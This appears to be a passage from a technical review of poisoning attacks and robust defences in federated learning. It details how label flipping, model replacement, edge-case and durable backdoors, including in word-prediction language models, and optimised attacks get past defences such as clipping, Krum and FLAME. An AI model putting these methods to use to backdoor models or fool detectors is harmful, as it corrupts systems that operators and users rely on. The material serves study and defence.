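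Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, replied that this comparison covers only how well the model fits the honest clients' training data. They found a gap between the two kinds of attacker on new data. They measured stability, the most that the model's loss on any example can change when one honest training record changes. An unstable model may fit its training data well and still do badly on new data. For convex losses and an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ updates that are most alike, data poisoning worsens stability by an amount of order $f/(n-f)$. When at least a third of the clients are malicious, forged updates can worsen it by order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With $n=100$ clients and $f=40$ attackers, these amounts are 0.67 and 1.41, ignoring constants.

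A case with three clients shows part of the reason. Two honest clients send 1 and −1, so the honest average is 0, and an attacker sends 2. SMEA keeps the two closest updates, 1 and 2, so it discards the honest −1 and returns 1.5. An attacker who forges updates can choose the 2 precisely, watch the training, and switch to a different value as soon as a small change in an honest client's data shows up. An attacker who poisons data has to choose the data before training begins, and the resulting gradients can't switch abruptly like this.

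The equivalence theorem doesn't refute this argument for attestation. Locking a client's dataset before training prevents the client from reacting, even if the data are false. But Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for forged updates when fewer than a third of clients are attackers, so they haven't proved that the gap exists in the federations most operators expect to run.

### Whether discarding outliers discards minorities

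Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that it could be unethical for robust aggregation to exclude a client merely because its data are outliers. In content moderation, for example, honest users disagree about which words are abusive, and a model that ignores unusual users may ignore a minority's views. In the opening example, the median gives no weight to two of the five clients, even though both are honest.

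Attackers can make the same argument. The paper points out that where there is no agreed right answer, a manipulative user can always insist that its data are honest. Plain averaging doesn't solve the problem for the minority either, since an attacker can use its influence on the average against them. Personalisation helps more, because a client with enough data can keep a model that reflects its own views, but the shared model still has to combine everyone's views.

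The objection is strongest against rules that pick a typical client, such as Krum and the median. Centred clipping and mixing keep more of the minority's influence, and on MNIST clipping matched plain averaging when nobody attacked. But no rule can give a lone unusual client its full influence while denying it to an attacker who sends the same update. To treat them differently, the operator needs information from outside the updates. A consortium can ask the tenth hospital about its patients, but a server that trains on anonymous phones can't check an unusual update this way.

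## Experiments: attacks by participating clients

The results of a simulated attack are established only for the dataset, compromised fraction and attacker knowledge that the researchers chose. The number of clients an attacker must compromise to reach a given fraction also grows with the size of the system. Reaching 1% takes one client out of 100, but 100,000 phones out of ten million.

### Label flipping

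In label flipping, a malicious client changes labels in its own data and then trains as instructed. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided image datasets evenly among 50 clients. The server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds and averaged their models. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats. The damage appears in the model's recall for dogs, the share of dog pictures that it labels correctly:

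| Malicious clients | Recall lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

At 40% the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% because dogs are one of ten classes. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this.

The effect of an attack depended heavily on its timing. When the malicious clients stopped after round 75, the model recovered to about the performance of one that was never attacked. When the final round included at least one malicious client, recall for the attacked class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, than when all five clients were honest.

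Malicious devices can also make up a larger share of each training round than of all devices. Phones typically train only while plugged in, so an attacker can increase that share by keeping malicious devices plugged in all day. Suppose 1% of devices are malicious and always available, while each honest phone is available 10% of the time. The malicious devices then make up 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of those the server can choose from. In Tolpegin and colleagues' simulation, raising the malicious clients' availability in later rounds could push the loss of recall above 20 points if at least 10% of all clients were malicious.

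A malicious share of ten percent could be a single hospital in a federation of ten, but it is implausible in a large federation of phones. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, also cites a counterargument that poisoning with false labels can be quite ineffective in a federation, because averaging dilutes it. Label flipping is also easy to notice, but *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) presents a way to disguise it. With this method, label flipping got past six more defences than it did without it, even when every label on the malicious clients was false.

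### Model replacement

A client that controls its update can overcome dilution by multiplying the update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called this model replacement. In their experiments the server computed

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the shared model, $L_i$ is client $i$'s model after local training, $n$ is the number of clients in the federation, $m$ is the number in the round and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With 100 clients and $\eta = 1$, each update counts for one hundredth.

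Suppose a parameter is 2.0 in the shared model and 3.0 in the attacker's backdoored model. Sending the difference of +1 would move the shared parameter by only 0.01, so the attacker multiplies it by $n/\eta = 100$, which moves the parameter by the full 1.0. The nine honest clients in the round have little effect on the result, because late in training their updates are small and mostly cancel. If these updates add up to 0.3, they contribute 0.003, and the parameter ends at 3.003. Doing this for every parameter replaces the shared model with the attacker's.

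The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds, and only the attacker had training pictures with that feature. After one malicious client took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time and accuracy on other pictures was unaffected. Ordinary data poisoning failed under the same conditions. In repeated attacks over 100 rounds, model replacement with 1% of clients under the attacker's control was as effective as data poisoning with 20%.

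For word prediction, the team treated about 80,000 Reddit users as clients and tried to make the model complete chosen phrases with chosen words. With eight malicious clients, the attack reached 50% backdoor accuracy, meaning that the model completed half of the trigger phrases as the attacker wanted. Data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many malicious clients, though the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in one place and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in another.

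Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, because the honest clients' updates were still large and overwrote them. The backdoor for green cars also faded faster than the one for cars in front of striped walls, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated that a server might reject abnormal updates. They trained the attacker's model to learn the backdoor, with a penalty for deviating from normal on whatever the server's detector measures. Krum made the attack easier because it adopts a single client's model. With no averaging to overcome, the attacker only has to submit a backdoored model close to the current one.

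Model replacement assumes that malware or the device's owner can alter the update, and it works best when the model has almost finished training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) therefore calls it highly effective but less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over many rounds.

### Clipping and rare inputs

A heavily multiplied update is very long, so limiting the length of updates is an obvious defence. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this defence on digits from 3,383 writers in EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Each writer was a client, and 30 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the team let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same kind.

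With no defence, the attack depended heavily on the fraction of clients compromised and grew weaker below 1%. The team then tested clipping updates to a maximum length, with one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of clients. The attacker knew the limit, so it could always send the longest update allowed. A limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, since 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. With 30 equally weighted clients, the attacker could then move the shared model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose, but adding a little random noise weakened the attack further. The team warns that a better attack might exist within the same limit.

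Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less effective for word prediction. Their backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled 5% of a round's 1,000 participants, and settings strict enough to stop it also made the model perform poorly. Differences in the data may explain much of this disagreement. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping reduced backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, while three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time.

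In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded to Sun and colleagues with backdoors that target rare inputs, which they called edge-case backdoors. Honest clients who write ordinary 7s correct a model that misreads them, but nobody corrects errors on inputs that hardly any honest client has. For EMNIST, the team used 7s from old Swedish church records, and for CIFAR-10 they labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

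Across five image and text tasks, these backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. The team then tested defences with one attacker taking part in every tenth round. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who only poisoned data got past clipping and a version of the geometric median but failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. An attacker who also controlled training, and kept its model within a chosen distance of the shared model, got past all of these defences. The backdoor weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same rare inputs, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of those inputs.

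Where Krum stopped the attack, it also excluded honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Adding enough noise to remove the backdoor also reduced accuracy, most of all on Southwest planes.

The paper adds a theorem about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters slightly to fool a finished model. Suppose that changing each of $k$ rare inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ would fool it. Then, under a condition on one layer of the network, a change to that layer's weights of size at most

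$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

causes the same mistakes on unaltered inputs and leaves the answers on ordinary training data as they were. Here $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples are in that layer. If the change is small enough, even a strict limit on length leaves room for it. However, the condition requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, which is unrealistic for a large dataset. The theorem also shows only that such weights exist, and a client still has to steer the shared model to them.

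Clipping prevents an attacker from taking over the model in one round, and it can stop backdoors on common inputs. It does much less against an attacker who works over many rounds and targets rare inputs.

### Distributed and durable backdoors

Later attacks spread a backdoor across clients or make it last. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of published attacks and defences, describes the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger into parts and gives each malicious client a different part to train on. For example, if the trigger is a mark made of four short bars, each of four clients adds a different bar to its pictures. No client's data contain the whole mark, but the finished model responds to it.

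Honest clients keep training the model after an attacker leaves, which can overwrite a backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) makes a backdoor last longer by storing it in parameters that honest clients are less likely to change. Most of the length of an honest update comes from large changes to a small number of parameters. The attack uses the previous round's update to identify these parameters and avoids changing them.

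The Neurotoxin experiments covered ten text and image tasks, with clipping on. Attackers supplied roughly 0.2% to 1% of all updates. In a word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy 11 rounds after the attacker stopped and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, the backdoor's accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Compared with the best existing backdoors, Neurotoxin's lasted only about twice as long. Production systems may train for thousands of rounds, so a backdoor that lasts 170 rounds is useful only to an attacker who takes part shortly before a release or can come back.

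In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the attacker instead uses its own data to simulate the next several rounds of honest training before sending an update. It then adjusts the update so that the backdoor still works after those rounds. In one test, 100 of 20,000 contributions were malicious, all at random points in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the earlier method. The team designed the attack against clipping alone and confirmed that it does not break other defences.

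A year later, *FTA* (2023) reported backdoors with flexible triggers that need much shorter updates than earlier backdoors did. They got past eight defences, including clipping, and had a success rate of over 98% on one set of handwritten characters. Clipping limits the length of updates, so it works only if backdoors need longer updates than ordinary learning does, and this result makes that assumption hard to defend.

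### Small shifts hidden in honest variance

To ruin a model's accuracy in general, not just on rare inputs, an attacker has to get the server to accept updates that make the average harmful. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) did this with small changes to every parameter. The paper studied distributed training in which all workers draw data from the same source, so the attacker can use the workers it controls to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter across honest workers.

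In the example from Baruch and colleagues, 24 of the 50 workers are malicious, two short of the majority needed to control the median. Some honest values lie far from the mean by chance, so if the attackers all send the same value and at least two honest values lie beyond it, the attackers control the median. The paper puts that value 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, because 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point and 4% of 50 is two. But only 26 of the workers are honest, so on average about one would lie that far out. The formula in *SoK* divides by the number of honest clients instead, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. With ten attackers instead of 24, 16 of the 40 honest values would have to lie beyond the attackers' value, and the largest shift with which they could expect to control the median would be about 0.25 standard deviations.

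The same trick works on Krum, for a reason that is easy to calculate. If honest updates vary independently in $d$ parameters, two of them are typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A malicious update that is exactly $z\sigma$ from the mean in every parameter has no random variation of its own, so its distance from an honest update is typically

$$\sigma\sqrt{(1+z^2)\,d}.$$

For $z$ below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, and Krum prefers it.

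Baruch and colleagues report that when 20% of workers were malicious, they could reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. The same approach planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 models without reducing their accuracy. Where the same clients return each round, the momentum that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend is a good defence, because it reduces the variation among honest clients' updates that makes malicious updates hard to detect.

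### Attacks optimised against a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round the attacker works out which way every parameter would move without an attack, then looks for updates that push the output of the server's rule as far as possible in the opposite direction. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the most harmful update that Krum will still select. The other malicious clients can send similar updates so that the harmful one has close neighbours.

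The paper considers attackers with full knowledge, who see every honest client's data and model, and attackers with partial knowledge, who see only those of the clients they control. It describes full knowledge as an upper limit on the threat, since such access is rarely possible. The attacker always controls fewer than half of the clients. For a neural network trained on MNIST with Krum, the attack raised the error rate from 11% to 75%. Data poisoning, including label flipping, had limited success against the same robust rules.

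An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can guess one and design updates against it. These updates often harm models trained with other rules too, though to varying degrees. The convergence theorems for these rules still hold during the attack, but as Fang and colleagues point out, they ignore constant factors, so a guarantee that allows an error 100 times larger has the same mathematical form.

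Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks (2021) dispense with the rule. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe it, Min-Max starts from the honest average and moves in a harmful direction. It stops when the malicious update's distance from any honest one would exceed the largest distance between two honest updates:

$$\max_i \lVert g_{\text{mal}} - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert.$$

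Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances. When honest updates vary independently in many parameters, Min-Max allows a shift of about $z = 1$ standard deviation in each parameter, where $\sqrt{1+z^2} = \sqrt{2}$. The permitted shift grows as the honest clients' data become more different. However, the attacker must know or estimate the honest updates, which is much harder when those clients have little in common.

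### Fake clients

Attacks that require control of 20% of clients seem impractical on phones, unless the attacker can create fake clients. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many identities. Raj P V and colleagues treat this as a prominent form of collusion, since the attacker uses all the identities towards the same goal.

To make up a fraction $\delta$ of a federation with $H$ honest clients, an attacker needs $\delta H/(1-\delta)$ fake ones. To reach 20%, the attacker needs 250 fake clients alongside 1,000 honest ones, or 250,000 alongside a million. To reach 1% alongside a million honest clients, the attacker needs about 10,000 fakes, or fewer if the fakes are always available and most honest phones are not.

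Cao and Gong's MPAF attack (2022) works with fake clients, which have no real data from which to estimate honest updates. The attacker picks a model that performs badly, and in every round all the fake clients send enlarged updates pointing towards it. Because the target never changes, the updates add up across rounds. Device attestation and membership checks make fake clients harder to create, but they don't stop an attacker who takes over genuine ones.

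### The assumptions behind the damage

| Attack | Share the attacker controls | What the attacker knows or can change | Defence | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, Tolpegin and colleagues | 10% or 40% of clients | Its own labels | None | Recall for dogs falls by 7.9 or 69.2 points |
| Model replacement, Bagdasaryan and colleagues | One client in one round | Its whole update; roughly how much the server shrinks it | None | Backdoor works almost 100% of the time |
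| Model replacement within a limit, Sun and colleagues | 3.3% of clients | Its whole update and the limit | Clipping at 3 | Backdoor largely fails |
| Rare inputs, Wang and colleagues | One client every tenth round | Its data and training; rare examples that few honest clients have | Clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, geometric median | Backdoor gets past each one |
| Neurotoxin, Zhang, Panda and colleagues | 0.2% to 1% of updates | Its whole update and the previous round's result | Clipping | Backdoor stays above 50% for 67 rounds instead of 11 |
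| Simulated future rounds, Wen and colleagues | 0.5% of updates | Its whole update and its own data | Clipping | Backdoor works 60% of the time at the end instead of 20% |
| Small shifts, Baruch and colleagues | 20% of workers | Its own workers' data, from the same source as everyone's | Robust rules | CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by 50% |
| Optimised against Krum, Fang and colleagues | Less than half of clients | The rule and, at most, every honest update | Krum | MNIST error rises from 11% to 75% |

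The successful backdoor attacks in which the attacker controls the update need 1% of clients or less, while attacks on general accuracy typically need tens of percent. Wen and colleagues note that researchers generally consider attacks on general accuracy infeasible in large federations that clip updates. Backdoors are therefore the greater concern for the operator of a phone keyboard. In a consortium of ten hospitals, two colluding members make up 20%, so both kinds of attack are possible.

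What an attacker knows matters as much as how many clients it controls. Model replacement requires little knowledge but works only if the server doesn't clip updates. Edge-case backdoors survive clipping because the attacker knows which inputs are missing from honest clients' data. The small-shift attack requires a good estimate of honest clients' updates, which is realistic when all clients' data come from one source but doubtful when the data differ from phone to phone.

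### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Some recent attacks work with fewer clients or less coordination. *DOPA* (2025) plants a backdoor using a single client and tests it against clipping limits of 1.0 and 0.1, clipping with noise, and FLAME, which groups similar updates, then clips them and adds noise. *XFED* (2026) attacks robust rules using malicious clients that don't collude, whereas Fang and colleagues' attackers share their data and models. If coordination is unnecessary, a defence can't rely on catching clients that act together. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, however, argues that a single client needs more poisoned data, which makes it easier to detect, and that its backdoor may fade as honest training continues.

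Attacks on general accuracy have become more selective. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes three of them. SINE keeps the direction of a malicious update close to that of honest ones, and FedIMP changes only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. DMPA perturbs updates differently in different subgroups so that the malicious updates don't form a recognisable cluster.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) presents backdoor attacks on federations that use differential privacy. These federations usually add much more noise than Sun and colleagues' defence did, and noise can sometimes help an attacker hide. Suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.07 and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before sending. The server then sees a spread of $\sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.12, so an attacker who stays within one standard deviation can bias its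 update by 0.12 instead of 0.07. This doesn't happen if the server adds the noise after combining the updates.

Attackers can also vary their behaviour. In the threat model of *EnCAgg*, each malicious client decides independently in every round whether to attack or send an honest update, and the honest updates can improve its trust score. Suppose each round has 20 clients, and each of the six malicious ones attacks half the time. On average three attack, so an operator might set a trimmed mean to drop the three highest and three lowest values. But four or more will attack in about 34% of rounds, and some of their values can then survive the trimming. Dropping six from each end would allow for all six attacking, but it would leave only eight of the 20 values to average, even when nobody attacks.

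## Experiments: detection and trust-based defences, and what re-tests found

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum use only one round's updates, so an attacker who stays within the spread of honest clients' updates can bias the result. Later defences give the server more information, such as each client's history or a small dataset held by the server. They also depend on further assumptions about the federation, which the original experiments often did not test.

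### Similarity between clients: FoolsGold

FoolsGold, from 2018, targets an attacker who runs many fake clients. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain in *SoK*, it assumes that honest clients have different data and send diverse updates, while fake clients with a common goal send similar ones. The server takes four steps:

1. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and keeps the output-layer parameters that matter most for predictions.
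2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients. This is 1 if their totals point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It lowers the weight of clients that closely resemble another client, with a correction for honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker.
4. It takes the weighted average.

Two fake clients that send (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, so scaling an update doesn't hide the match. But an attacker with a single client has no matching client to reveal it, and honest clients with nearly identical data can look like fakes. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues tested FoolsGold on MNIST with 20% of clients malicious. The error rate was 9% without an attack and 37% under the Trim attack, which Fang, Cao and colleagues had designed in 2019 against the median and the trimmed mean.

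### A clean dataset at the server: FLTrust

In FLTrust, the server holds a small clean dataset and computes its own update $x_0$ on it in every round. It then gives each client $i$ a trust score based on the angle between the client's update and its own:

$$S_i = \max\big(0, \cos(x_i, x_0)\big).$$

The server rescales every update to the length of $x_0$ and averages them with the scores as weights:

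$$F = \frac{1}{\sum_i S_i}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert x_0\rVert}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\,x_i .$$

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (3, 4). Their scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the server shrinks the second update to (0.6, 0.8). An attacker who sends (−100, 0) gets a score of zero, so the result is (0.71, 0.69). If the attacker sends (60, −80) instead, its score is 0.6 and the result becomes (0.68, 0.24). The attacker can't reverse the direction of the server's update, but it can still do damage at right angles to it.

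FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority of clients because it relies on the server's own data instead, but that data has to resemble the clients' data. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues object that a server can hardly know how its clients' data is distributed, and that holding such a dataset may conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

### Clustering, clipping and noise: FLAME

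FLAME defends against backdoors in three steps. The server first groups updates by direction, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and keeps the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all updates. Finally, it averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that median, aiming for the smallest amount of noise that removes a backdoor.

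If five updates have lengths 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 30, the limit is the median, 1.5. The operator doesn't have to guess a threshold, and a minority of attackers can't push the limit beyond the honest range. The clustering step is less secure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *EnCAgg* that honest updates can be scattered while carefully made malicious ones form a dense group, which the server may mistake for the honest one.

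### Consistency over time: FLDetector

FLDetector predicts what each client should send next and treats large errors as suspicious. For client $i$ in round $t$, the prediction is

$$\hat x_{i,t} = x_{i,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model and $\hat H_t$ is an estimate, from earlier rounds, of how updates change as the model moves. Suppose a client last sent 1.0, the model has since moved by 0.4, and updates fall by 0.5 for each unit of movement. The prediction is 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A client that sends 0.82 has an error of 0.02, and one that sends −1 has an error of 1.8.

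The server averages each client's errors over several rounds and checks whether the clients fall into separate groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training. The method assumes that honest clients are predictable, that attackers are not, and that the same clients return every round. Khan and colleagues therefore consider it incompatible with cross-device federations, where a phone rarely takes part twice in a row.

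### Repair after an attack: FedRecover

FedRecover starts after someone has identified the malicious clients. The obvious remedy is to train again without them, but this repeats all the work. FedRecover instead has the server store every model and every client's update during the original training, and then estimate what the honest clients would send the second time:

$$\hat x_{i,t} = x_{i,t} + \hat H_{i,t}\,(\hat w_t - w_t).$$

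Here $x_{i,t}$ and $w_t$ are the stored update and model, and $\hat w_t$ is the model under repair. The server requests exact updates from clients in the first few rounds, at regular intervals after that, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and in the last few rounds. With 20 warm-up rounds, 10 final tuning rounds and a correction every tenth round in between, each client computes about 20 + 197 + 10 = 227 updates over 2,000 rounds, instead of 2,000.

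The storage can be large. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB for a small MNIST model. More importantly, the repair depends on how accurate the initial list of malicious clients is.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals try to recognise attackers even when honest clients differ a lot. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) has the server learn normal behaviour during "safe rounds". In each round, the server clusters the clients' last-layer updates by cosine similarity and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in the denser group. Afterwards, it accepts a client with similarity $s_i$ only if $|s_i-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

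The team tested GShield with 50 clients and measured recall for the class whose labels the attackers changed. On CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network traffic records, with 25% of clients malicious and five safe rounds, recall was 76.8% with GShield and below 0.3% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was much smaller, with recall of 92.3% for GShield and 88.8% for the trimmed mean. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because on the traffic data all four older defences did much better with 10% of clients malicious than with 5%, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between runs.

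GShield's greatest weakness is its assumption that nobody attacks during the safe rounds. In the image tests, up to 15 of the 50 training rounds were safe. If an attacker is present from the first round, its updates could become part of the baseline. The experiments also covered only label flipping, which is one of the easier attacks to stop.

EnCAgg is designed for attackers who switch between honest and malicious behaviour. It requires at least two clients that are known to be honest. The server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they differ most, then clusters them, using the distance between two known honest clients as the threshold for closeness. A small generative model then adds artificial points at the edge of the honest cluster, which can connect honest outliers to it when the server clusters again. The server then discards the artificial points. Zhang, Yang and colleagues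 report better results than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news recommendation dataset. However, they assume that attackers don't know the aggregation rule. An attacker who knew it could try to place its bias outside the two directions that the server examines.

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) reports attack success rates below 10% and high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Krum, which requires the operator to choose a setting, was the only other method in the comparison that greatly reduced backdoors without losing accuracy. All the robust rules performed about equally well against label flipping and random updates, so a test with only those two attacks couldn't have ranked them.

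### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found six recurring faults in how their authors had tested them:

| Pitfall | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Intrinsically robust datasets | About 30% used only MNIST |
| Homogeneous client data | About 50% gave all clients similar data |
| Slow-converging algorithms | About 40% had clients take single gradient steps |
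| Limited federated settings | Only 24% tested a cross-device federation |
| Naive attacks | About 40% used simple ones, such as random noise or label flipping |
| Unfair metrics | Only 4% evaluated clients individually |

They then re-tested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, usually with 20% of clients malicious.

The dataset alone could decide whether a defence seemed to work. An attack that Fang, Cao and colleagues had optimised for the trimmed mean reduced accuracy with Federated Averaging by less than 1% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST with slight noise added to the data, but it missed every malicious client on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client is a real writer. The writers' updates already differed so much that malicious ones did not stand out.

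Heterogeneity had a similar effect within one dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, making the clients' data less alike lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% under the same attack. A stronger attack, which recalculates the most harmful direction in every round, reduced it to 51%. The results also depend on how researchers simulate heterogeneity. A popular method sorts clients into groups, each with extra examples of one class. Clients within a group then have very similar data, and the trimmed mean still reached 75% at the method's most uneven setting.

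Slow training algorithms distort results in the other direction, because they give an attacker more rounds to do damage. In FedRecover's original evaluation, training on MNIST took 2,000 rounds of single gradient steps, and the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. With Federated Averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96%, which left little for FedRecover to repair.

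On harder data, FedRecover fell short of the original accuracy by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. It also had trouble beating retraining from scratch. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients computed exact updates in a fifth of the rounds. Retraining from scratch for the same number of exact rounds reached about 80%, without storing anything.

The naive attacks mattered most for FLDetector. Khan and colleagues designed an attacker that computes the update the server predicts for its client, then sends that update with a small harmful shift added. Since each prediction starts from the client's previous update, the shifts can add up. If the attacker subtracts 0.1 every round, its prediction error is always 0.1, but after ten rounds its update is 1.0 lower than it would have been. On MNIST with single gradient steps, FLDetector missed all the malicious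 clients and expelled 45% of the honest ones.

Such mistakes also weaken FedRecover, which uses a list of suspected attackers to repair a model after an attack. On FEMNIST, the attack cut accuracy from 82% to 66%. When the list missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly included 30% of the honest clients, the repaired model reached only 67%.

The team also simulated training a language model with more than 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, as clients. With plain averaging, the model lost no accuracy when the attacker controlled less than 2% of clients. An attacker would need over 6,000 devices to reach 2%, so a defence that seems essential with 100 clients may be unnecessary with 300,000. But the team tested only attacks on general accuracy, and backdoors can work with far fewer compromised clients.

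The sixth pitfall, unfair metrics, can hide the damage an attack has done. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% under attack with balanced classes. But the average accuracy per class was only 27%, because accuracy stayed high on the one full class and fell sharply on the other nine.

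### A benchmark of 17 defences

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared 17 defences under the same conditions. They ran 15 attacks against each defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms and with similar or different data across clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks aim to reduce overall accuracy. The other seven, label flipping and six backdoor attacks, are targeted. The table gives mean results for plain averaging and seven of the defences. DnC, which has not been described yet, finds the direction in which updates vary most and discards the updates farthest out along it.

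| Defence | Accuracy under general attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | Did not run | 47.9% | Did not run |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
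| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

No defence is best in every column of the table, but FLAME is the best compromise. FLTrust protects general accuracy best, though the benchmark gave its server data from the same source as the clients' data, which a real operator may not have. On CIFAR-10 it let almost half of the targeted attacks through. This is plausible because a client that trains mostly on good data and adds a few backdoor examples sends an update in nearly the same direction as the server's own update. Multi-Krum protects best against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but it is less accurate than plain averaging under general attacks on MNIST.

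Bucketing, which had improved Krum in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments, did worse than plain averaging on both datasets. The number of attackers may explain this. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 4 of 20 clients were malicious. With two clients per bucket, the four attackers can corrupt four of the ten buckets, but Krum's guarantee covers at most three corrupted buckets.

Every defence did worse against general attacks when clients' data differed. With single gradient steps on MNIST, FLAME's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 55.0% and FLTrust's from 95.4% to 88.3%. FLTrust was the only defence that averaged around 80% in this setting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists when clients' data differ, whatever the type of attack.

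In experiments on MNIST, accuracy under general attacks fell by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC, 20% with FLAME and 35% with Krum as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%.

### Old rules with extra updates: FoundationFL

FoundationFL, from Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, adds copies of one client's update before it applies the median or the trimmed mean. If $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ hold the largest and smallest values of each parameter, each client's score is

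$$s_i = \min\big(\lVert x_i - x_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert x_i - x_{\min}\rVert\big)$$

and the server copies the update with the highest score. By default it adds half as many copies as there are clients.

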